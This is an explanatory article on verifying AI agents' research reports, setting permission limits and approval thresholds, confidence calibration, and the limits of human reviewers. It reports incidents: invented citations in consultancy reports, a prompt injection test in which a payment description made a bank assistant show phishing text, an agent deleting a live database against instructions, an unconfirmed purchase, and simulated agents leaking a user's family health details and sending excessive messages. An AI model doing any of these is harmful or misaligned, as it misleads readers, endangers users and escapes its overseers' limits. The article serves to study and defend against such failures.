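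50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58 = about 57%

The reader would have to check 38 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false one.

A 5% error rate is realistic. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, admitted that two of its 2025 reports contained sources invented by AI. In one of them, researchers found that 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. The same article reports that South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 because at least six of its 67 sources didn't exist. Checking ten of those sources at random would have had a 64% chance of finding at least one fake.

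If the growth rate is one of the three false claims, a reader who checks ten claims at random has a one-in-six chance of checking it. A reader who checks the six decisive claims will open the growth rate's source and find the error by reading the passage closely.

This method finds fewer errors. If the false claims are scattered at random, the six decisive claims include at least one false claim about 28% of the time, compared with 43% for ten random claims. But an error that the reader misses among the other 54 claims doesn't change the recommendation. It can still embarrass the company if the report is public, or harm a competitor that the report describes wrongly.

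The method also fails if the reader marks the wrong claims or if a source is mistaken. A few random checks are therefore worth adding, because they give a rough idea of how carefully the agent worked. If one of five random claims is false, the reader should distrust the rest and either check them all or have the report redone.

### Finding what isn't there

Omissions are harder to find than false claims because the reader has no statement to check against a source. Fluent writing makes omissions even harder to notice. A colleague who ran out of time might leave an empty heading or a note to look up prices, but an agent's report usually reads as if it were complete.

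Luebbert and her team build tools for tracking virus outbreaks. In a post for Anthropic, they describe asking Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, to retrieve a set of Ebola virus sequences from a public database. The correct set had 266 sequences. The agent returned 106 on the first attempt, 15 on the second and 5 on the third.

The two smaller sets were visibly incomplete, and an analysis of one dated the origin of the 2014 West African outbreak to 1922. The set of 106 sequences looked plausible but included none from Guinea, and this omission moved the estimated start of the outbreak from January to April. Checking that each of the 106 sequences was genuine would not have revealed that the Guinean ones were missing.

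Repeating the request did reveal the problem, and a reader can check a report the same way. If two runs name different competitors, at least one list is incomplete. Before opening the report, a reader can also write down the questions it has to answer. Someone who has listed prices, subsidies and a shortage of installers will notice if the report never mentions installers.

Better tools can prevent some omissions. Newer models did much better on Luebbert's test, and the best averaged 91% accuracy across 120 requests. When the team gave the agents a program that runs each search the same way every time, all of them scored above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%. Such a program works for a database with a known structure, but it can't list everything that a report on heat pumps should discuss.

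### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, the Australian government hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The 237-page report cost A$440,000 (about US$290,000), and the government published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then told journalists that it was full of invented references, according to Fortune (2025).

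Letters and emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show how convincing these references looked. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. Crawford confirmed that neither existed, although she had written a book on the rule of law and blog posts with similar titles. Another reference gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to the journalist who contacted the department, Deloitte cited the article to justify principles for designing software, but Carney had argued in it against excessive conditions on welfare.

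Tadros and Karp (2025) revealed in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the report also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The corrected version removed more than a dozen references and footnotes to sources that do not exist.

The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyse computer code. But Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and it confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors. Formatting citations may have seemed too minor to check, and a rule that people must review only the analysis an AI system writes would not have covered it.

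Neither Deloitte's review nor the department caught the errors before publication. Searching a library catalogue would have exposed the missing books within minutes, and opening the judgment would have exposed the quotation. Deloitte (2025) admitted in its apology that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the price. Deloitte agreed to repay it, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). It maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. Deloitte was judging its own work, though its claim may be true of the findings based on computer code. If a cited source doesn't exist, the writer has to check what else supports the sentence rather than just replace the footnote.

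### KPMG's withdrawn report on AI agents

A similar case in 2026 involved a report about AI agents. KPMG, another large consultancy, published the report in October 2025. It withdrew the report after several organisations, including the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and Swiss Federal Railways, disputed what it said about their use of AI (Constantin, *KPMG pulled its AI report*, June 2026).

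GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found that only five of the 45 citations in KPMG's report correctly pointed to their source, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. The others were misleading, partly invented or too vague to verify. GPTZero benefits from such discoveries, but the organisations' own objections support its main finding. GPTZero blames AI for many of the errors, while KPMG said only that it was reviewing what had happened.

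Checking two of these citations at random would have given a 99% chance of finding a faulty one. Other errors were in claims without citations. The report described Sara, a robot assistant at the airline Emirates, as a mobile chatbot that can change passengers' flights, which it can't do. It also said that just over 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, although KPMG's own survey from the same month gave 71%. The quickest way to check claims like these is to ask the organisation concerned, which for the survey figure was KPMG itself.

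### Whether a finding is new, and whose it is

A report can describe a finding accurately but wrongly claim that it is new. A dispute over an enzyme shows how hard such a claim is to check.

Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made a discovery in viruses that infect bacteria, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. They had asked it to search a huge database for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to review.

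One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature before filing its report. Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs, but they don't yet know what the system does. Goel (2026) points out in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that biologists already knew of the enzyme. Anthropic presented the repeats and a partner gene as the new part.

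Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says these are the same systems he has studied since 2022. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that his team had identified the repeats more than a year earlier but hadn't published them. Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the systems with Claude. The New York Times reviewed messages and other records that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his research.

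Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He told CNN his results might have reached Claude through its training, but he thinks it more plausible that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on users' conversations, its biology team can't read them, and it knows of no earlier publication describing the system.

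Both sides could be right about the main facts, since Claude may have found the system independently even if Mestre's team found it first. Anthropic's statement about training addresses Mestre's first explanation but not his second. Outside scientists would need the exact instructions to judge how much people guided the agents, and Anthropic didn't include them in its report. Mestre's dated drafts could show what his team knew and when.

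The agent's literature search couldn't have found an unpublished paper, but other checks might have helped. A company that Mestre advised filed a patent application in 2023 that covered the enzymes, and applications normally become public after 18 months. A patent search might have led to Mestre even if the application didn't mention the repeats. Asking specialists would probably have worked too. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that many people in the field knew about these systems.

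### How much checking is worth the time

Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months to do the kind of search its agents finished in under a day. That comparison excludes the time people spent reviewing the 19 reports and testing the result in the laboratory. Measured checking times are also scarce for ordinary business reports, so a company should time its own staff doing the checks.

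Suppose an analyst would need roughly 16 hours to research and write the heat pump report. Checking six decisive claims at 15 minutes each would take an hour and a half, checking the calculations would take half an hour, and looking for contrary evidence would take an hour. The whole check would take three hours, so using the agent would still save 13 hours.

If the analyst also checks the other 54 claims at ten minutes each, the total rises to 12 hours and the agent saves only four. At 15 minutes each, the full check takes 16.5 hours, longer than writing the report from scratch. Asking for a shorter report reduces the checking time. With 20 claims, six of them decisive, a full check takes less than five and a half hours if each of the other 14 claims takes ten minutes.

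How much to check depends on what the reader will do with the report.

| Use | Sensible check |
|---|---|
| Background reading or ideas for a meeting | None, if nobody repeats the claims as fact |
| A decision that is cheap to reverse | The decisive claims |
| A factory lease or a large investment | The decisive claims, calculations and contrary evidence, plus a few random claims |
| A published report, court filing or advice to a government | Every claim, citation and quotation, as well as a search for contrary evidence |
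| A patent application or an announced discovery | The full check, plus a patent search and questions to specialists |

A report can move down this table after someone has checked it. If a manager copies a paragraph from a background report into a client presentation, the client will reasonably assume someone has verified it. The manager should first look at the record and check whatever nobody has opened.

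## Which actions an agent may take alone and which need approval

People can check a research report before they act on it, but a refund or a trade takes effect almost at once. Whoever deploys an agent that can issue refunds or place trades has to decide beforehand which actions it may take alone, and make sure it can't take the others without approval.

### Limits outside the model

The most reliable limits are in the software around the language model, because they still hold when the agent has misunderstood the case.

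| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent can see orders but not change them | It gives a wrong answer or reveals private data |
| Separate account | Refunds come from an account that holds $2,000 | It loses the $2,000 |
| Narrow credential | The agent's login opens one customer's records and expires when the case closes | It makes a mistake with that customer |
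| Cap per action | No refund above $100 | It pays many small refunds |
| Cap per day | No more than $1,000 in refunds a day | It loses up to $1,000 every day until someone notices |
| Delay | A new bank account for refunds takes effect after 24 hours | Nobody looks during those 24 hours |

Most of these limits don't cover a risk that another can. For instance, Robinhood's cap on each trade doesn't limit the total loss, but its separate account does. A delay is useful only if someone learns about the action in time to cancel it. For example, if a shop texts the customer's old phone number whenever the bank details change, the real customer has a day to stop a thief.

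The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires. The agent's credentials should expire when the job is done, and software should check its permissions at every request, not just once at the start. The agent shouldn't be able to change its own permissions or edit its own logs.

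The agencies illustrate the risk with a hypothetical purchasing agent. Its owner gives it broad access to the company's finances, email and contracts for convenience. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acts under the agent's own login. If the agent could only prepare payments, the attacker would still need someone else to approve them.

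### Prompt injection and the weakness of written instructions

A language model receives one stream of text containing the company's instructions, the customer's message and whatever the agent has looked up. The agent can therefore mistake text in an email or a web page for an instruction. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which doesn't require access to the agent itself.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says he thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection, and advises them to limit the damage it can do. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. This fix doesn't work for prompt injection, because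 a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, without distinguishing commands from data.

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test in which their security company, Blue41, sent a €0.02 payment with a specially worded description to a customer of the online bank bunq. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description along with the other data. It could then show the customer a convincing phishing message, meant to trick them into giving away passwords or money, inside the bank's own app. Blue41, which earns money from preventing such attacks, helped bunq secure the assistant.

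Read-only access wouldn't stop this attack, because the deceived customer can move the money. The bank also has to control what the assistant displays, for example by having ordinary software remove links and phone numbers from its answers.

An instruction such as "never refund more than $100" is only text in the model's input, so it makes mistakes less likely but doesn't prevent them. Agents also break instructions when nobody is attacking them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries make unsafe actions more likely.

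A company can have code check every tool call, but someone has to write the rules that the code applies. Several systems have the agent's own model write new rules for each task. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested this approach on 15 open models, most of them small. In three such systems, the rules let attacks through on 14, 13 and 11 of the 15 models. Larger models may write better rules, but it is odd to have an agent write the rules meant to protect it from its own mistakes.

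CapLite instead uses a fixed rule that allows a change only if the user's request states whom or what the change will affect. If a user asks an agent to pay $80 to a particular account, an email the agent reads later can't redirect the money. But the rule would also block "pay the attached invoice" if the account number appeared only in the invoice. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into code that checks each tool call without using a model. This suits a shop with a stable refund policy, although the code will also enforce any mistake in the policy.

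David C also passes on a design principle: an agent reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. A shop could have an agent without any tools read emails and pass only an order number and an amount to a second agent, which can pay refunds. An attacker's wording then never reaches the agent that controls the money. A false amount still could, so the refund tool has to compare it with the order. Attackers usually need several attempts to find wording that works, so a series of rejected tool calls is worth investigating.

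### When approval is worth its cost

Many actions that fall within these limits could still be wrong, and a person could review each of them first. Whether that pays depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is wrong
- *L*, the loss if it is wrong and goes ahead
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer catches the error
- *c*, the cost of the review, including any harm from the wait

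Without a review, the average loss per action is *p* × *L*. With a review, the company always pays *c*, and still suffers the loss if the action is wrong and the reviewer misses it:

average cost with review = *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

The review is worthwhile if this is less than *p* × *L*. Subtracting the errors that get through anyway leaves:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors. The reviewer earns $36 an hour and needs five minutes per refund, so *c* is $3. Review then pays if the loss is greater than:

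$3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7) = about $214

Reviewing a $40 refund would cost $3 and save 56 cents on average, so the agent should pay it without approval. Reviewing a $2,000 refund would save $28 on average, so it needs approval. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's escalation rule is the special case in which the reviewer never makes a mistake (*d* = 100%). In that case, refunds above $150 would need approval.

The loss can be less than the full sum. If the shop recovers half of the money it wrongly pays out, it should require approval only for refunds above about $429. With a trade, the loss is usually a small part of the order. Say a wrong order costs an investor 3% of its value on average, counting price changes, trading costs and tax. With the same *p*, *d* and *c*, orders above about $7,100 need approval. Reviewing a $10,000 order saves $4.20 on average, slightly more than the review costs. If waiting for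 approval costs another $5 because prices are moving, the review costs more than it saves, and the investor has to rely on caps.

An order's size can also understate its risk, because selling an option can lose far more money than the sale brings in. Trading limits should therefore cap the possible loss as well as the amount paid.

The loss from a false research claim depends on where the claim will appear. Suppose 5% of claims are false, a check costs $10 and the checker again catches 70% of errors. Checking a claim is then worthwhile if an error in it would cost more than about $286. A false background figure in someone's private notes might cost $50, so nobody needs to check it. In a published report, the same figure could discredit the whole document. Deloitte's refund to the Australian government came to several thousand dollars for each non-existent source in its report, and at that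 rate every claim in a published report is worth checking.

### Repairing the rule

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the error rate. If a shop tests its agent on 100 refunds and finds two errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.24% to 7%, so the threshold could be anywhere from $61 to $1,800. A cautious shop would start at $61 and raise the threshold as it collected more results. With 20 errors in 1,000 refunds, the range narrows to $140 to $350. The shop also needs a separate estimate for each kind of action, because a claim for a lost parcel is harder to judge than a cancelled order.

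Tests on ordinary cases don't measure the risk of an attack. An attacker who finds wording that makes the agent pay will use it repeatedly, and nearly all of those payments will be wrong, so limits set outside the model have to cap the loss.

Errors also tend to come in groups. Suppose the agent pays 1,000 refunds of $40 a day and gets 2% of them wrong. If the errors are scattered, reviewing small refunds wastes money. But the same error rate could come from occasional faulty updates that make all 1,000 refunds wrong on one day in 50, with no errors on the other days. A reviewer who checks the first five refunds each morning, before the rest go out, then has a 99.8% chance of noticing the fault on a bad day, if each check is independent. The five checks cost $15 a day and save almost $800 a day on average.

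The solution is to review a few actions of every kind, however small, especially after a change to the model or the policy. A daily cap on refunds helps if a fault makes the agent pay far more of them than usual, but not if the number is normal and all of them are wrong.

A large action can go through without approval if it is split into many small ones. The agent could pay the $2,000 refund as 50 refunds of $40, perhaps only because it refunds 50 items one by one. The refund tool should add up everything a customer has received over, say, 30 days, and compare the total with the $214 limit. The sixth refund of $40 would bring the total to $240 and need approval. The tool should also add up payments to each bank account, in case one thief is using several names. If the company runs more than one agent, payments by all of them should count towards the same totals.

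Some losses can't be sensibly valued in money. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a simulation by Vals AI in which six agents tried to recover the price of a train ticket after the claims deadline. The user had told them to try everything possible. Claude Fable 5.1 read in a confidential email that the user's mother was ill and told five organisations about her illness. Any monetary estimate of the harm to the family would be arbitrary, so it is simpler to list actions that always need approval, whatever the calculation gives. The list might include sharing health information, threatening legal action, signing a contract or deleting records.

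In the same simulation, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including 50 to the office of the local member of parliament. Almost any of these messages would have passed the approval rule on its own, because a single unnecessary email does little harm. A cap of five messages a day would have stopped at least 112 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight messages in 12 simulated weeks, but TechRadar notes that Vals AI ran each model only once, so the results are weak evidence about how the models generally differ.

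Reviewers also miss more errors as they get busier. If the shop lowers its threshold and sends a reviewer 300 refunds a day instead of 60, the share of errors they catch might fall from 70% to 30%. Review is then worth its cost only for refunds above $500, and reviewers miss more errors in those large refunds too. The shop should limit the number of cases per reviewer and give them those with the largest *p* × *L*. Any other action that needs approval has to wait, even if nobody answers in time, because otherwise the agent would act without approval whenever reviewers fall behind.

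With these repairs, the permissions for three agents might look like this:

| Agent | Alone | Alone, up to a cap | Only with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Look up the customer's orders | Refunds of up to $214 per customer in 30 days | Larger refunds, new bank details, closing an account |
| Portfolio assistant | Read holdings and prices | Orders of up to $7,100 in total per day | Larger orders, borrowing, selling options, withdrawals |
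| Research agent | Search and read public pages | Paid databases, up to $20 a day | Publishing, sharing confidential material |

Fixed lists like this are one way to set risk-based triggers for approval, which CNA reports the FSB now expects of financial firms. In customer support, there are also other reasons to pass a case to a person, such as the customer asking for one.

### Using the agent's confidence as a trigger

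An error rate of 2% is an average over easy and difficult cases. If an agent could tell which of its actions were likely to be wrong, people could review only those.

This requires the agent's confidence to be calibrated, which means that it matches how often the agent is right. Of all the cases in which a calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it gets 80% right. Here is an invented agent, calibrated and handling 1,000 refunds:

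| Stated confidence | Refunds | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 5 |
| 95% | 300 | 15 |
| 80% | 150 | 30 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 |

The company can choose how confident the agent must be to act alone. A stricter requirement prevents more errors but leaves more work for people.

| Agent acts alone at | Refunds it handles alone | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Any confidence | 1,000 | 70 |
| 80% or more | 950 | 50 |
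| 95% or more | 800 | 20 |
| 99% | 500 | 5 |

Under the approval rule, a review is worth its cost if the chance of an error exceeds *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*). For a $40 refund, this threshold is 10.7%, so an agent that is 95% confident can act alone. For a $100 refund, the threshold is 4.3%, so 95% confidence is too low but 99% is enough.

This becomes expensive if the agent is overconfident. If it were right in only 90% of the cases where it reported 99%, it would make 50 errors among those 500 refunds instead of five. At $100 a refund, reviewing all 500 would have saved a net $2,000. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a theoretical study of agents that can pass work to a stronger model, Shaikh (2026) also concludes that confident mistakes are the main problem, and that better calibration helps more than a more sophisticated system for assigning the work.

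Besides being calibrated, an agent has to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, an ability that researchers call discrimination. If the invented agent reported 93% confidence for every refund, it would be perfectly calibrated, because it gets 930 of the 1,000 right, but nobody could use its confidence to choose which refunds to review.

### Do agents know when to ask?

Rabanser and colleagues measured both properties in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks, but not on a test of general assistance that involves web browsing and files, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A model's confidence may therefore be more useful in support than in research, though the customer-service result comes from only 26 airline tasks. Wrong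 charges and refunds were the most common violation in the airline tasks, so a company should keep its caps on payments.

In other tests, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found more overconfidence, which appeared in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%. But in individual conditions, its estimate ranged from 38 points too low on loan decisions to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A company that looked only at the average would trust the model too much on some tasks and waste reviewers' time on others.

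Some coding agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*). The estimates were best calibrated when the researchers asked the agents to look for faults in the work. Agents also tended to be slightly better at telling successes from failures before they started than after they finished. A company could therefore ask for an estimate before the work begins and a search for faults at the end, but it would have to test whether this helps outside programming.

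An agent can also ask a question instead of stating a percentage. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential details from 300 tasks. One task was to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database, without a definition of "quick". The agents had a tool for asking questions of another language model, which played the part of a person and supplied a missing detail if the question was relevant. The table shows the results for the 150 database tasks. A model passed a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

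| Model | Passed with all details | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

The two OpenAI models rarely asked, while Gemini asked more but often about the wrong thing. On software tasks, none of the four models passed more than 10% when it had to ask. These figures exaggerate how often agents would fail in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever pass without asking. All four models also have newer versions. But the test shows that an agent can be very good at a task and still not notice that it is missing a fact it needs.

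An agent needs to be able to ask questions partway through a task, not only at the start. Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could read just the request. Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it also completed more tasks, including in a field it hadn't trained on.

An agent's confidence in each step of a long task is hard to combine into one figure for the whole. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, all ten are right about 90% of the time. If the errors always occur together, the figure is 99%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that errors within a task are related, so multiplying the figures gives the wrong answer. In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated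 confidence didn't consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task, which is often when an agent pays the refund or places the order.

A model's internal activity may predict an agent's success more accurately than the model's output does. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) found this for three small open models on programming and database tasks. A company that rents a closed model over the internet usually can't see this internal activity.

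For now, agents should request a review when they are unsure, but high confidence is a poor reason to skip one. A support agent that is unsure about a $40 refund should ask, while a $2,000 refund needs approval even if the agent is certain. Similarly, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, but want the people who design or run the system to decide which actions require approval. Requiring approval regardless of the agent's confidence also protects against prompt injection, since an attacker who can change what an agent does may also be able to make it sound confident.

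A company that wants to let an agent act alone on small sums when it reports high confidence should first test it on the company's own past cases, separately for each kind of request. To show that an agent is wrong less than 1% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, the company needs about 300 cases with that reported confidence and no errors. It should repeat the tests for each new version of the model.

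## What human reviewers and automated monitors catch

Approval prevents a mistake only if the reviewer notices it. The refund calculations assumed that reviewers catch 70% of an agent's errors, but in a recent experiment with a coding agent, people caught only 39%. Companies therefore need to know why reviewers miss errors, what helps them catch more, and how many more automated monitors can catch.

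### Why people approve mistakes

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer may follow a wrong suggestion, such as an agent's proposal to refuse a valid refund request. They may also overlook a problem, such as an owner missing from a bank's client file, because the machine didn't flag it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions if the correction took extra effort. Those who viewed AI more favourably also made fewer corrections. A wrong refund amount is more likely to be noticed than a wrong discount rate in a company valuation, because it takes less work to check.

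Reviewers' attention also fades when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer handles 60 cases a day. If the agent gets 1% of them wrong, the reviewer sees an error about every two days. At 0.1%, the average gap between errors is more than three working weeks, and on the days without one, clicking "approve" without reading gives the same result as careful work. Someone who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. To find out whether reviewers still read the cases, a company has to measure the share of errors they catch, because the share of correct decisions will be high either way.

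Approval can become a habit. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One checked the system's work at first but stopped after it kept doing well. Others described approving commands without examining them, or asking for one fix after another without reading what the agent had changed. These users kept busy, so a log of their clicks could have looked like supervision.

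Automation bias varies a lot between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found it had recruited online workers who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. Paying reviewers per case creates a similar incentive, which may also have contributed to Alibaba's workers putting in less effort when they took over late.

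### What reviewers caught in experiments

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts.

Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught a defect. In 79% of the attempts where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. Sixteen participants caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking as more thorough for the one they caught.

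Programming skill helped, with advanced programmers resolving 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no difference. A company choosing someone to review refunds should therefore prefer a person who knows its refund policy to one who knows AI. Participants who caught a defect also spent a larger share of their time without typing, possibly because they were reading, so the company shouldn't judge reviewers by how active they are.

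A wrong suggestion can mislead even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A real product with that many errors would probably lose its users' trust.

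### Remedies for automation bias

One possible remedy is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (about 7% of all assessments) introduced one. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public abandoned a correct first answer for wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy.

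These rates aren't comparable with the radiologists' results, although they look far better. The AI's advice was right in many of the 560 assessments, so when it was wrong, the experts accepted it more than 7% of the time. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much judging first helps. Judging first does leave a record of the reviewer's independent opinion, and a disagreement with the AI shows which cases need a second look.

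A reviewer who reaches an answer before seeing the agent's has to repeat the agent's work. This is practical for a refund, where the reviewer reads the customer's message and the order, enters an amount, and only then sees the agent's proposal. For a market report that takes 16 hours to write, repeating the work makes sense only for one or two decisive figures.

A company can also measure how many errors reviewers catch by mixing cases with known mistakes into their queue. Suppose eight reviewers each get one planted case a day. After 20 working days they have seen 160, and if they caught 112, their catch rate is 70%, give or take seven points. At six minutes a case, this takes 16 hours of the reviewers' time a month. The planted mistakes have to resemble those the agent makes, and the software must keep planted cases from taking effect if a reviewer approves them.

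Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, but probably not for long. In the programming experiment, some of the agent's mistakes visibly failed the automatic checks. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came in the task right after one of these failures, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

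Telling reviewers what they missed may have a longer-lasting effect. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success with hidden errors rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. But everyone received this feedback, so practice could explain the improvement. Both rounds also presented the tasks in the same order (no error, hidden error, visible error), which some participants may have noticed.

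Showing the evidence beside the agent's claim saves reviewers time but hasn't clearly made them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that lists a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. The extra confidence could lead reviewers to stop checking too early.

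What the display shows probably affects what reviewers catch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations of an AI system's decisions don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An agent's explanation of why it refused a refund is just more of its output, so the display should also include the order record and the relevant paragraph of the policy for the reviewer to check it against. Correcting a refund amount should take no more clicks than approving it.

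### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose an agent handles 5,000 cases a day and escalates 10% of them, and each takes a person six minutes:

5,000 × 0.10 × 6 minutes = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours

At seven working hours per person, that takes 7.1 people, so the company needs eight. Together they have 56 hours. If one is ill, the other seven have 49, and ten cases are still waiting at the end of the day.

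Now suppose a new returns policy confuses the agent and the escalation rate doubles to 20%. The work rises to 100 hours a day, enough for 15 people, but the company still has eight. If the team keeps spending six minutes on each case, it finishes 560 a day and leaves 440 unfinished. After five days, 2,200 customers are waiting, and clearing the queue would take the whole team almost four days even if no new cases arrived.

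If the reviewers instead try to finish all 1,000 cases, they have less than three and a half minutes for each. Suppose one escalated case in ten contains an error, and reviewers catch 70% of errors when they have enough time. On a normal day of 500 cases, they miss 15 of 50 errors. If hurrying reduces their catch rate to 40%, they miss 60 of 100 errors on the busy day, four times as many.

The size of the effect of hurrying is uncertain. In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but part of the extra time went into fixing the code. In the tissue experiment, time pressure didn't make experts follow wrong advice more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

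A company should decide in advance what happens when the queue exceeds a limit. It could stop the agent from taking the kind of case that caused the increase, bring in trained staff from other teams, or review the most expensive cases first and tell the other customers how long they will wait.

### Rules, risk scores and a second model

Automated monitors can look at all 5,000 cases, including the 4,500 that the agent didn't escalate.

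| Monitor | How it works | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Flags any refund sent to a bank account that is less than a day old | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Risk score | Combines signs such as the amount, the customer's history and the number of failed tool calls into one number | New kinds of error that don't resemble past ones |
| Second model | Reads the conversation and the tool calls, and judges whether the agent acted properly | Errors that also convince the second model |

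Rules are cheap to run and predictable, so they work well for enforcing clear limits. A second model can detect that an agent misinterpreted the customer, which is hard to do with a rule, but it costs more to run and can misinterpret the customer too.

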